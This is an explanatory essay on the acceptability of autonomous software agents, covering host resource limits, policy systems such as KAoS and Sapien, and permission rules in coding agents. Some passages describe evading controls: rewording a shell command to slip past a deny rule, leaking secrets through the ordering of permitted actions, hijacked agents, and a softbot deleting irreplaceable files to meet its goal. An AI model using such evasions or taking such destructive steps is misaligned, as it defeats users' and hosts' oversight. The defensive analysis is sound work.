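# What Makes Autonomous Software Agents Acceptable: Computing Resources, Conduct and the Law

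## Who has to accept a software agent, and what they are asked to accept

A software agent is a program that pursues a task for someone and chooses some of its own steps without constant supervision. Shopping has been a stock example since the 1990s. Jim White, who helped lead the design of an early agent system at the software company General Magic, describes a shopping agent in his *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996). John wants to buy a Canon EOS A2 camera at the lowest price in his area. To find it himself, he would have to search three telephone directories and call about 25 shops. Instead, he enters the model and the area into a program on his handheld computer. Fifteen minutes later he has the names of three shops, one of which sells the camera for $70 less than his local shop.

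Suppose the program also places the order. John is the user, the person or organisation the agent acts for (older papers often say "owner"). The company that built the program or runs it for him is the provider. A host is a person or organisation whose machine runs the agent or answers its requests. Here the hosts are the shops and the directory service that supplies their addresses. A bystander is someone the agent affects who neither uses nor hosts it, such as another customer whose page loads slowly because agents are crowding the shop's server.

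The user chose the agent and the provider hopes to profit from it, but hosts and bystanders may have done neither and can still be harmed by its mistakes. Jacob Wobbrock's Stanford thesis *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (1998) describes a hypothetical assistant that looks for the lowest price on a ski boat and buys theatre tickets, and lists what could go wrong. The tickets might be fraudulent, which harms the user. The agent might enter a forbidden system and obtain classified information, which harms a host. The boat might be stolen, which harms its rightful owner, a bystander who has never heard of the agent.

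An agent's state is what it has to keep between steps to finish its task: data, memory, credentials and, in some systems, the exact point the program had reached. White prints the code of a shopping agent that stores five variables: the client's name, the product, the price the client will accept, the price the agent found, and any error that cut the trip short. Even a state this small is worth protecting, because a shop that could read the price the client will accept would know that it need not go any lower.

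### Where the agent runs, and what it takes

What a host has to accept depends largely on where the agent's code runs. In Telescript, the system White describes, it runs on the host's machine. John's agent is a mobile agent. Its code and running state move from his handheld across the network to someone else's computer, where it resumes at the next instruction. It goes first to the directory, collects the entries for camera retailers and drops those outside John's area. It then visits the remaining shops in turn, gets a quote from a resident program that represents each shop, and keeps the details only if the shop makes the top three. Finally, it returns home and reports.

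The code was moved because the network was slow and expensive for a handheld in 1996. White's example is deleting old files from a server. A computer that directs the work from a distance needs one exchange to fetch the list of files and another for each of the $n$ files it deletes. Each exchange takes two messages, so the total is $2(n+1)$. An agent that travels to the server and decides there which files to delete needs only the message that carries it. Deleting 100 files therefore takes 202 messages from a distance and one with an agent.

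To provide this saving, the host gives up processor time and memory, possibly for a long while. If the price is too high, White's shopping agent waits in the warehouse's computer for it to fall. His imaginary warehouse cuts its prices by 5 per cent on the first of each month. A client who wants 10 per cent off has to wait for the third cut, because two cuts leave the price at 90.25 per cent of the original. The agent therefore stays for at least two months, unless its own time limit sends it home first. White expected that hosts might charge for an agent's "room and board". He also noticed that users are less likely to spot an agent misbehaving when it works unattended on a server, and his system let hosts cap an agent's lifetime, size and computation.

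Other agents, such as web robots, run outside the host's computer and send requests to its server. Martijn Koster, who ran a web server and wrote an early code of conduct for robots, defines a robot in *Robots in the Web* (1995) as a program that retrieves a document and then, recursively, all documents referenced in it. He thought names like "spider" and "wanderer" were misleading because the robot itself does not move. A cloud agent that uses online shops also sends its requests from outside, since it runs on its provider's servers.

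Here the host runs none of the agent's code, but it still uses processor time to prepare the answers and bandwidth to send them. In 1995 both were easily exhausted. Koster simulated 20 simultaneous retrievals from his own server, and within minutes the machine had become very slow. In the week he wrote the paper, a robot made 170 retrievals in a row and crashed a server that had been running well for weeks. A modern shop's server can handle far more, but any capacity a robot uses is still unavailable to other visitors. Searches also load a server much more heavily than simple page requests do, and comparing prices involves a lot of searching.

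Koster's comparison closely fits John's errand. Someone looking for a bookshop checks the Yellow Pages, picks a few shops and visits those. A robot run by an individual "would walk into all shops in the area asking for books". One such robot is merely inefficient, but Koster worried about how many people might run one, and he was glad that some robot authors had agreed to cancel their releases.

Koster also asked what the host gets in return. A company may think serving customers is worth the cost of the bandwidth but serving robots is not. He thought the web community might tolerate a robot that gathers data for an index everyone can search, but object to one that works for a single person. John's agent works only for him, but the objection is weaker against a shopper than against someone who only collects pages, because John may buy the camera.

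The staff time an agent takes up is the easiest burden to overlook. When a server is suddenly busy, somebody has to find out why and whom to contact. Koster's *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) therefore told robot writers to send the robot's name and a contact address with each request, to be reachable while it ran, and to fetch one page a minute rather than one a second. Koster wrote that he had been ready to strangle one person who wasted his time by getting round a site's barriers just to show how hard it is to limit access on the web.

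A shop that did nothing received no mobile agents, because it had to install Telescript's software before any could run there, and that software rejected agents whose users it could not identify. A web server answers more or less anyone by default, so its owner has to act to refuse an agent.

The newest arrangement divides the agent between the user's machine and the provider's. The best-documented case is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Corynne McSherry and two other lawyers filed in support of Perplexity, describes its parts as an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an "Assistant" inside that browser, and a set of AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If John asks for a camera on Amazon, the browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity,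 whose servers return an instruction about where to go next. The browser then requests the next page, and the process repeats until the camera is in the basket. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. John's password stays on his machine, as does the cookie, a string of characters Amazon uses to recognise him after he logs in.

The brief is advocacy, but the appeals court that heard the case described the screenshots and instructions in much the same way. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes the passage. According to EFF, the digital-rights group behind the brief, the court also said that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

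Amazon probably gives up little computing, because no foreign code runs on its servers and an errand that goes page by page should use about as much of it as a human customer does. Data matters more. Amazon alleges that Comet passes at least some of what it obtains from the site to Perplexity's servers, and the pages on screen can include a customer's past purchases. McSherry and colleagues reply that the vast majority of Amazon's pages are public anyway. Amazon also gives up staff attention, because a shop that wants to treat agents differently from people must first tell them apart. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send an identifying "user-agent string", the same label Koster had asked robot authors to supply in 1993. Amazon sued and won an injunction in March 2026, but it lasted only until the appeals court's ruling that August, according to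 Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

These arrangements belong to different periods. Web robots date from 1993, when the web was becoming too large to browse by hand, and the earliest counted servers. Mobile agents followed from about 1994. AT&T built a service on Telescript, Sony and Motorola made handhelds that ran it, and in 1995 NTT, AT&T and Sony announced a joint venture to bring it to Japan. But White conceded in 1996 that the electronic marketplace his agents were meant to shop in did not exist yet, and by about 2004 the surge of work on mobile agents had largely ended. Since 2023, "agent" has mostly meant a program that uses a large language model to choose its next step. It can read a page designed for people, so a shop need not prepare for it or even know about it.

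### Control and reassurance

Donald Norman, one of the founders of cognitive science, divided the problem of acceptability into a technical part and a social part in his 1994 essay *How Might People Interact with Agents*, reprinted in a 1997 book on software agents. The technical part is to devise a computational structure that guarantees that everything is under control. The social part is to "provide reassurance to the user that all is working according to plan".

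For reassurance, Norman wanted users to be able to find out what an agent had done for them and always be able to trace its actions back and undo them. Private matters should stay private, and nothing expensive or unwanted should happen without explicit permission. On John's errand, the agent could compare prices on its own but would need his approval to order the camera. Norman expected people to want a report of every action at first and to find such reports annoying later. They would still want to be able to ask for one, much as people check bank statements in which they seldom find an error. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this.

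He did not offer reassurance as a substitute for control. He thought people's distrust of automation was justified by its record, and he himself would not fly in a plane without pilots. An agent can meet the social requirement and fail the technical one, for example by sending John a clear and accurate report every minute while it overloads 25 shops.

John is also the only person in that example who has been reassured. Norman's sentence is about the user, although he also considered people on the receiving end. He had watched a demonstration of an e-mail message that released an agent on the recipient's computer. The agent asked permission to search the recipient's address book, then sent what it found back to the sender. The demonstration was benign, but Norman could easily imagine an agent that did something other than what it had asked to do. Just opening such a message makes the recipient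 a host and everyone in the address book a bystander. Koster's guidelines offer hosts some reassurance, since a name, a contact address and a person within reach all help an administrator to trust a robot. The people in the address book have little beyond Norman's call for legal systems to take up privacy.

### The rival answers

Later writers disagree about how much each part should count and whose consent an agent needs. The engineers who built policy systems defined a policy as an enforceable, precisely specified constraint that someone imposes from outside the agent. On this view, John's agent is acceptable if it cannot exceed its limits, however badly it is written. Researchers on mobile agents also wanted to protect the agent from the shop, which must not read or alter the program's state while running it. Many website owners hold that an agent needs the host's permission, so John's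 agent may not use a shop that refuses agents. Perplexity and its supporters hold that an agent has the same permission as its user, so John may send a program to any page he could open himself. Others stay closer to Norman's social part and ask whether the people involved can understand what the agent is doing and interrupt it.

A single errand can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. John's agent might keep within every limit on its computing and still visit a shop that has told it to stay away. Supporters of the different views also disagree about when using someone else's machine becomes a harm, who pays if the agent orders the wrong camera, and whether technical limits could ever be enough.

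## The view that enforceable limits make agents acceptable

Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida and his colleagues argued in *Making Agents Acceptable to People* (2003) that people can tolerate an agent's autonomy if explicit policies limit it and they can change those policies while the agent runs. They considered limits necessary because the freedom to work without constant supervision lets an agent do jobs that ordinary software cannot, but also lets a buggy or malicious agent do severe damage.

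The group wanted limits that hold for any agent, including one whose author has never heard of them, because a shop that receives agents from thousands of strangers cannot check that each was written to behave well. Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues adopt Norman's division of the problem into technical and social parts in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, a paper they submitted to a 2003 conference. They use policy to address the technical part and hope it will also help with the social part, since rules can govern how agents give feedback and respond to people.

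### What counts as a policy

The group's full definition of a policy is an "enforceable, well-specified constraint" on whether and how a subject performs a "machine-executable action" in a given situation. "Enforceable" means that somebody can stop the action or respond to it, so a mere request is not a policy. "Well-specified" means that a computer can test the rule. It can easily test "pay no more than $400", but for "don't be a nuisance to small shops" it would have to work out what a nuisance is. A machine-executable action is something a program does that other software can detect, such as opening a file or sending a payment, so a rule against planning to overspend would not qualify. The subject is whoever the rule binds: one agent, a class of agents, a group, or everything running on a particular machine. Because the rule depends on the situation, the same action can be acceptable at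 one moment and not at another. For example, John's agent may pay for the camera only after he has approved the price.

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish policies from norms. Koster's request that robots fetch one page a minute is a norm in their sense, because it works only if the robot's author reads it and chooses to comply. Designers usually settle norms in advance or leave agents to learn them, whereas an administrator can change a policy while the agents are running. A policy also binds agents that have not consented to it and may not know it exists, so even the simplest program can comply. Finally, policies prevent bad actions "wherever possible", while norms rely on rewards and sanctions. Of these differences, a host probably benefits most from not needing consent, since it seldom knows who wrote the agents that arrive.

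Policies are either authorisations or obligations. A positive authorisation permits an action and a negative one forbids it. A positive obligation requires an action, and a negative one waives a requirement that would otherwise apply. John's agent might be permitted to compare prices, forbidden to pay more than $400, required to file a receipt for every purchase, and excused from that requirement for purchases under $20.

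What an agent may do is different from what it can do. An action is possible if somebody could carry it out in the situation, and performable if this particular agent could. Paying $600 for a camera is possible, and John's agent can do it if it holds his card number, but the $400 limit forbids it. Forbidding an agent to do something it could never do has no effect. Filing a receipt may be obligatory and permitted, but the agent cannot do it without access to John's accounts. If the rules make an action both obligatory and forbidden, they contradict each other, and somebody has to fix them before the agent faces that conflict.

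Prevention works only for authorisations because, as Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge, software can block a forbidden message but not a failure to send a required one. Suppose an agent must report to its supervisor every five minutes. A monitor can check for the report and, if none arrives, try to fix the fault or reduce the agent's permissions. That is a sanction after the fact, which policies were supposed to avoid. Bradshaw and colleagues also propose an "enabler", a component that requests the agent's status every five minutes and sends the report on its behalf.

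### One rule at work

The group's worked example comes from the Coalition Agents Experiment, an international project that used agents to model a military coalition. The fictitious country of Arabello has just joined the coalition. A coalition agent is searching for a hostile submarine, and an Arabello intelligence agent has reports from a grid of underwater sensors. Arabello is willing to share reports on one class of enemy submarine but nothing about other ships, including its own.

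The coalition's default allows any action that no policy forbids. Arabello's headquarters is stricter and forbids its agents to communicate with anyone outside. The administrators then add a higher-priority exception that allows the intelligence agent to send messages to coalition members if the messages pass a "semantic filter", which examines their content.

The ban and the exception contradict each other. KAoS, the group's policy system, sorts the rules by priority and uses a theorem prover to check whether they cover any of the same actions. It keeps the exception as written and cuts the ban back as little as it can, which leaves three narrower bans. The intelligence agent may not write to outsiders who are not in the coalition, it may not send coalition members anything the filter rejects, and no other Arabello agent may send messages outside. Once an administrator approves the result,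 KAoS distributes the new rules to the programs that enforce them.

This handles the contradiction well, but the secrecy of Arabello's own ships now depends on the filter. If a report describes both an enemy submarine and the Arabello frigate following it, the filter must either pass or block the report, and priorities cannot settle which.

### How KAoS enforces its rules

An administrator enters rules through a graphical tool, which translates them into DAML, a markup language that lets software reason about the things it describes. A directory service stores the rules, resolves conflicts between them and passes each one to the "guards" responsible for the agents that the rule covers. The guards activate "enforcers", which intercept particular kinds of action and check whether the rules allow them. Since the directory service has already done the difficult inference, a guard needs little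 computation when an agent acts.

In early tests on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III computer, resolving conflicts took a fraction of a second, although loading each new policy into the theorem prover's database usually took about ten times as long. *Making Agents Acceptable to People* reports on a larger system with over 1,000 agents and hundreds of policies, where answers to authorisation queries averaged less than a millisecond. At that speed, an agent that needs 200 permissions on an errand waits less than a fifth of a second for all of them, so checking every action is practical. These timings do not show whether the policies forbade the right actions.

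How firmly a rule holds depends on where it is enforced. An operating system or virtual machine can enforce rules on every program it runs, however the developer wrote it. The group's own virtual machine, Aroma, could also limit the resources a program used. An agent platform's enforcer binds only the agents that register with it properly. On one such platform, developers had to replace a single reference in an agent's code to bring it under KAoS. Agents that kept the old reference typically got very few permissions, which gave developers a reason to replace it.

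This matters for John's errand. A shop that ran White's travelling agents could have enclosed them in a virtual machine with its own rules. Comet's code does not run on the systems of the shops it visits, so they cannot enclose it in this way, though they can still control which pages they serve and which orders they accept.

### Rules inside the agent

An older idea is to build the rules into the agent. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have three laws in their "positronic brains", as Roger Clarke notes in an essay on what the laws imply for information technology. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

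Bradshaw and colleagues read Asimov's stories as showing how hard even a few simple laws are to apply. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* retells one of them, "Runaround", in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch selenium from a place with dangerous gas. The danger drives it back when it gets close, and the order draws it forward again when it retreats, so it goes round in circles. The humans free it by risking their own lives, which triggers the overriding law to protect humans. KAoS checks for conflicts when an administrator enters the rules, but it could hardly detect in advance a conflict that depends on how much gas the robot meets.

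Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied built-in rules mathematically in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a planned building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that had to negotiate every encounter might do little else. A convention such as keeping to the right avoids head-on collisions without negotiation.

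In their model, a social law is a set of pairs $(a, \varphi)$, each of which forbids action $a$ in any state where condition $\varphi$ holds. The designer chooses "focal" states that agents need to be able to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. Other agents can wreck the plan if the law is too loose, and the agent may have no legal plan if the law is too strict.

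They tried this on robots moving about an $n \times n$ grid. One law makes every robot follow the same winding route through all $n^2$ points. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot has to take 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. A more elaborate law sets up one-way lanes and priority rules at junctions. If there are few enough robots, a trip that would take $t$ steps on an empty grid then takes at most $t + 2n + o(n)$, where the last term becomes negligible compared with $n$ as the grid grows. A trip of $n$ steps therefore takes at most about $3n$ on a large grid.

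Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so the search can become unmanageable for large systems, although designers need to do it only once. There may also be several useful laws, and *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) studies minimality and simplicity as grounds for choosing among them.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys, and one robot that drives on the left is enough to break them. Shoham and Tennenholtz end by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Policies are meant for cases where an agent does not obey.

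Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, shared the concern about acceptance. They predicted that people would refuse to accept autonomous agents until researchers found a credible way to make them safe. Their example is a "softbot", or software robot, that has orders to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, they give the agent's planner a constraint:

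$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}))$$

For every $f$, either a copy is on tape or the file still exists. More generally, let $C$ be the constraint, $W_0$ the initial state of the world and $W_j$ its state after the plan's $j$th action. A plan is safe if, for every action and every substitution $\theta$ of particular things for the variables in $C$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta.$$

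Anything that satisfied the constraint at the start must still satisfy it after each step. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed at the start.

Deleting `paper.tex` would violate the constraint unless the file is on tape, so the planner can either free the space another way or copy the file to tape before deleting it. This is an advantage over an external enforcer, which would block the deletion without finding a way to make it harmless. Weld and Etzioni also define a weaker constraint, `restore`, which makes the agent tidy up afterwards, for instance by recompressing files it had to open. A direct order from the user overrides `restore` but never `dont-disturb`.

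Their method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information and that nothing else changes the world while it works. Neither is true of an agent shopping on the web. A shop also cannot tell whether a visiting agent contains such a planner, so the planner's safety mainly reassures the person who installed it.

### Actions that no rule names

External rules also have a weakness, because a policy can govern only the actions that its vocabulary can describe. KAoS started with a vocabulary of about 80 classes and 40 properties, which developers were expected to extend for each application. The system's default determines whether an action outside that vocabulary is allowed. Bradshaw and colleagues call a system that permits everything not explicitly forbidden a "democracy", and one that forbids everything not explicitly permitted a "tyranny".

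A tyranny is often the safe choice for a narrow job, but it blocks every harmless action that nobody thought to list, and it does not catch harm done by permitted means. Weld and Etzioni's softbot needed permission to delete files to do its job. Arabello's intelligence agent could pass on a secret through the order in which it sent acceptable submarine reports. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation in *Sapien*, a policy system developed at Google for language-model agents, since a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of its permitted actions.

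*Making Agents Acceptable to People* concedes that policy alone cannot prevent every unwanted event. Better enforcement will not prevent them all either, because the rule itself may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based check on agents' tools, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If a rule fails to prohibit a bad action, a perfectly reliable enforcer will allow that action every time.

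The objection shows that enforceable limits cannot guarantee complete safety, but they can still prevent specific harms. If an enforcer stops every payment above $400, no single payment by John's agent can cost him more than that, even if the agent does something nobody foresaw.

### Permission rules for language-model agents

A language model produces only text, so a surrounding program has to carry out the "tool calls" it proposes, such as requests to send an e-mail or run a command. An enforcer can be placed between the model and that program.

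Many agents have no enforceable limits. According to *NOMOS* (2026), developers commonly put the written policy in the model's instructions and rely on the model to comply. For example, an airline's agent might be told not to change basic-economy bookings. In the terms of the older debate, this instruction is a norm, and like a social law it depends on the agent's compliance. *NOMOS* describes software that turns the written policy into external checks. These rely only on what tools have returned and what users have written, never on the model's own account of events, and they decide in microseconds. Having another language model review each action was much slower. In 250 simulated airline conversations, it required 347 extra model calls and increased the average running time by 74 per cent.

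*Agentao* (2026), which describes a program for running such agents, defines the check as a function that takes the tool, the arguments of the call, the current state of the system and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". "Allow" and "deny" correspond to KAoS's two kinds of authorisation. *Agentao* adds "prompt", which means that the program stops to ask a person.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works in much the same way. Its rules allow a tool call, deny it or require the user's approval, and the program enforces them regardless of the model's instructions. A user can change a rule during a task, and the change applies from the next tool call. If a rule denies an entire tool, the program hides that tool from the model. Claude Code thus has all the features that Bradshaw and colleagues used to distinguish policies from norms.

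It resolves conflicts differently, though. Denials always override permissions, so a ban on all `aws` commands, which control Amazon's cloud services, also blocks the one such command that a narrower rule allows. Under this scheme, Arabello's administrators would have had to write the three narrower bans themselves instead of adding an exception. But nobody can accidentally weaken a ban by adding a permission elsewhere.

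The naming problem is worse here than it was in KAoS, because one tool lets the agent type commands into a shell, where the same action can be written in many ways. A rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, does not cover `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic acknowledges that rules of this kind are not a security boundary around a program. It recommends a sandbox for a firmer limit, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the agent words it. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch, which is left to the operating system, from when it must ask.

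An organisation may also want limits that its own staff cannot remove. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they cannot reverse a denial in the university's central settings. The sandbox is harder for the agent to get round than these denials, but users can loosen it by giving sandboxed commands access to more files, because permission to read overrides a ban in the sandbox.

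These rules are harder to write for a general-purpose agent. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool that sends money, which the agent needs to "refund the person who sent me money last week" but should not use when summarising an inbox. A fixed rule must either allow the tool in both cases or forbid it in both. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. That model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious web page or e-mail cannot influence the rules. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, then lets it send money only to someone on that list and only in the amount that person paid.

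Tests of Sapien used two sets of tasks and assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. Its policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 62 to 85 per cent on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. A simple list of allowed tools could stop only about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. Agents working under the policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. But up to 38 per cent of the attacks on the longer tasks remained possible, and according to the paper, there is generally no policy that admits only appropriate actions. Ordinary code cannot check whether an e-mail faithfully summarises a document, so Sapien passes that question to another model, much as KAoS relied on Arabello's filter.

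Several agents can also cause harm together, for example if one reads a confidential file and another posts information from it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that traces such connections between agents, so a rule can take account of where information came from.

*Trident* (2026) gives an administrator final authority over rules written task by task. The administrator writes a "root policy" that neither the agent nor its user can change. In the paper's example of an office agent, this policy limits payments to $5,000 and to vendors already on file. A language model then writes a narrower policy for each task. With approval, the agent can go beyond the narrower policy, but never beyond the root policy.

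Whoever writes a policy decides whom it protects. In the coalition experiment, Arabello wrote rules to protect itself. Sapien's policies come from the user's request, and the system does not check whether that request is good for anyone else. If John asks his agent to check 25 shops every minute, a policy that reflects his wishes will allow it. Sapien's notation has a short form for this kind of permission, `search_web*`, which lets an agent search the web any number of times. Weld and Etzioni had wanted agents to be thrifty as well as safe. They considered requiring agents to use as little of a resource as possible, but an agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the thriftiest one.

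## How a host measures and limits what an agent consumes

A host can limit which resources an agent uses, how much it uses and how fast. A host that runs John's shopping agent might control its access by letting it read the catalogue but not the sales records, its total use by giving it 60 seconds of processor time for the visit, and its rate of use by never letting it take more than a tenth of the processor. In *D'Agents*, a paper on a mobile-agent system from Dartmouth College, Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998) wanted all three kinds of limit. Access rules protect private information, and limits on amount and rate keep an agent from crowding out other users.

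A host needs to limit both the total processor time an agent uses and the rate at which it uses it. Without a limit on the rate, John's agent could use its 60 seconds all at once and hold up every other agent on the machine for a minute. With only the one-tenth limit, an agent that stayed busy for two months could use six days of processor time. Unlike processor time, memory is given back when the agent leaves, so a host limits how much an agent holds at any moment. It also needs to limit the length of the visit to be sure of getting the memory back.

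All this assumes that the agent's code runs on the host's machine. A website can count an agent's requests and perhaps charge for them, but it cannot meter computing that happens elsewhere.

### Why early sandboxes let agents exhaust a machine

Safe Tcl, a system for running untrusted scripts, used two interpreters. The script ran in one that lacked dangerous commands. If it tried to open a file, for example, the other, trusted interpreter checked the request and carried out a safe version. The list of commands to guard also included ringing the computer's bell and enlarging a window to fill the screen. Java's system code made a similar check before starting an external program. It called a method named `checkExec` on a "security manager", which could refuse.

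But these sandboxes acted only when a program called something on the list. A loop that adds one to a number forever makes no such call, so the security manager never runs and the loop uses as much processor time as the operating system gives it. A program can also fill the memory without triggering a check, because creating an object is a basic operation of the language. Any sensible rule would allow each of these steps, since they do harm only through their number.

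The developers of mobile agents knew about the problem. In *A Security Model for Aglets*, a paper on IBM's Java-based mobile agents, Karjoth, Lange and Oshima (1997) list "resource exhaustion" among the possible attacks and define it as deliberately using a resource so heavily that other users' service suffers. They could name only two agent systems that controlled consumption, Telescript and Agent Tcl, which Dartmouth later renamed D'Agents.

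### Telescript's permits

In January 1994, Phil Agre asked about "wild agents" in RISKS, an online digest about the dangers of computers. Valente (1994) replied for General Magic in *Safety in Telescript*. Every Telescript agent carried a permit that recorded its limits. One limit was its allowance, the total it could spend on resources, counted in "teleclicks".

An agent received its permit when it was created, and renegotiated it whenever it reached a machine that someone else controlled. The place it was trying to enter could examine the permit, the name of the agent's user and the kind of program it was. Cryptography made the user's name hard to forge. The place could then turn the agent away, admit it under its existing permit or impose a tighter one, such as 100 teleclicks for the visit. If the agent exceeded a numerical limit, the Telescript engine, the program running it, destroyed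 it immediately.

White explains how the limits combined. The user, the place and the "region", a set of places under one operator, could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all of them allowed. For a numerical limit $L$, this means

$$L = \min(L_{\text{user}}, L_{\text{place}}, L_{\text{region}}).$$

If the user allows 1,000 teleclicks, the region 500 and the place 100, the agent gets 100. IBM's model for aglets also applied the lowest limit. If the user allows ten seconds of processor time at each stop and the host allows five, the aglet gets five. Karjoth and colleagues call the user's preferences "no more than a statement of intent", because the aglet relies on the host to apply them. The host can depend more on its own limit because it enforces that limit itself.

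An agent had to share its allowance with any agents it created, so it could not get more by copying itself. If an agent with 1,000 teleclicks made nine copies, the ten of them would have 1,000 in total. *Info on Telescript*, a note from 1994, describes secure permits as crucial because without them an agent could go on cloning itself until the machine crashed. The note also gives an example in which teleclicks work as money, and a place charges an agent 30 of them for access to a resource.

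Destroying an agent protects the host but loses whatever the agent has learned. White's shopping agent therefore gives itself a temporary permit for 90 per cent of its time and computation. If it exceeds this permit, it receives a warning instead of being destroyed, and it uses the remaining 10 per cent to get home. With an allowance of 1,000 teleclicks, it stops shopping at 900. But the program calculates this reserve before it leaves home, so if the warehouse allows it only 100 teleclicks, the engine will destroy it long before it reaches 900. A more careful program would read its permit again on arrival, which Telescript allowed.

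Some of Telescript's limits covered a whole journey, such as the number of times an agent could move. According to Gray and colleagues, these were simple counters that went down as the agent travelled. They worked only if every machine on the route was trustworthy.

### Resource managers in D'Agents

D'Agents gave each host a more detailed way to decide what a visiting agent could use. When an agent arrived, the server checked its digital signature, accepted or rejected the agent, and recorded which user it belonged to. The server then started an interpreter for the agent's language. If the agent tried to open a file, an enforcement module in the interpreter passed the request to a "resource manager", a separate program that looked up the user in a list of rights and limits. The module carried out the manager's decision and stored it, so that repeat requests for the same file needed no further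 messages between the two.

Six managers covered files, code libraries, external programs, the network, the screen and what the group called "consumables". Consumables included processor time, elapsed time, moves to other machines, the number of child agents and the depth of the family tree. An agent started with a small allowance of them and had to request more. Agents written in Tcl, Java and Scheme were all to use the same managers, so an administrator could change a policy once for all three languages. However, the Java and Scheme enforcement modules were unfinished in early 1998.

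Because limits depended on the user, a server could reject agents whose users it did not recognise or admit them with very tight limits. An agent also became anonymous if it passed through a machine that the next host did not trust, because that machine might have altered it. John's agent might therefore get a full allowance at one shop and almost nothing at the next. His program could instead send a new agent to each shop and wait for it to report, but that brings back some of the network traffic that mobile agents are meant to avoid.

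Gray and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still attack a D'Agents host by running a tight loop, flooding the local server or the network with requests, taking all the available memory, or keeping the disk busy with random reads. Most of these attacks depend on how fast an agent uses resources, and D'Agents could limit an agent's total processor time but not its rate of use. The group thought the attacks would be easy to prevent if performance did not matter. For instance, a rule that no agent may take more than a tenth of the processor leaves nine-tenths of it idle when there is only one visitor. The group concluded that doing better would need help from the operating system.

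An agent can also use little on each machine but a great deal overall. Suppose an agent creates two children on other machines, each child creates two more, and so on. After 20 generations there have been $2^{21}-1$ agents, or about 2.1 million, though none has created more than two. D'Agents dealt with this within one organisation by sending a record of past consumption with each agent and terminating any agent that exceeded its allowance for the group of machines. This does not work between organisations, because a host has no reason to trust a record from an unknown machine.

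### Counting inside Java

If several agents share one Java virtual machine, the host has to track which of them is using the memory. Grzegorz Czajkowski and Thorsten von Eicken of Cornell University built JRes in 1998 to keep accounts of processor time, memory and network use for each thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) or group of threads. JRes rewrote a program's bytecode, the compact instructions that a Java virtual machine executes, so that creating an object also updated an account. If a thread went over its limit, JRes called a function supplied by the host, which could, for example, stop the thread.

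Czajkowski (1999) argued in a mailing-list message, *Re: Resource Management Resources*, that the virtual machine should do this accounting, and that adding it sooner would lead to fewer incompatible versions. He had already tried this by moving the accounting into an experimental Java system without changing the JRes interface.

J-SEAL2, a Java system for mobile agents that appeared around 2000, took the opposite course. Its developers wanted it to run on any standard virtual machine, so they counted bytecode instructions instead of measuring time. Their software divided each program into straight stretches of code and added an instruction to each one that increased a counter. If stretch $i$ has $n_i$ instructions and runs $k_i$ times, the total is

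$$C = \sum_i n_i k_i.$$

An endless loop of six instructions adds six to the counter on every pass, so the host can detect the loop even though it never calls a guarded method. The count is also the same on fast and slow machines, which is useful for billing. But it is only a rough measure of time, because some instructions take longer than others and the counter misses work done in non-Java code.

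Counting also adds to a program's running time. Walter Binder, one of J-SEAL2's developers, later helped to extend the method to Java's standard libraries and examined where the extra time came from. The overhead varies between programs because the bookkeeping adds proportionally more to short stretches of code. If it takes four instructions, a six-instruction loop grows by two-thirds, but a stretch of 60 instructions grows by less than 7 per cent. To reduce this overhead, Binder's article proposes predicting the path a program is likely to take.

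### Limiting the rate

A common method of limiting a rate is the token bucket. The host gives each agent a bucket that holds at most $b$ tokens and adds $r$ tokens per second, discarding any that do not fit. The agent pays a token for each unit of the resource and has to wait when the bucket is empty. In any period of length $t$, it can spend the tokens that were there at the start, which is at most $b$, and those that arrive during the period, which is at most $rt$. Its use $U(t)$ therefore satisfies

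$$U(t) \le b + rt.$$

Suppose each token allows one second of processor time, with $b = 2$ and $r = 0.1$. The agent can use at most $2 + 6 = 8$ seconds in a minute and $2 + 360 = 362$ seconds in an hour, which is just over a tenth of the processor. With a full bucket, it can run at full speed for $2/(1-0.1)$, or about 2.2 seconds, so a short query finishes without delay. An endless loop then drops to a tenth of the processor. This partly meets the Dartmouth group's aim of a limit that does not slow every agent all the time.

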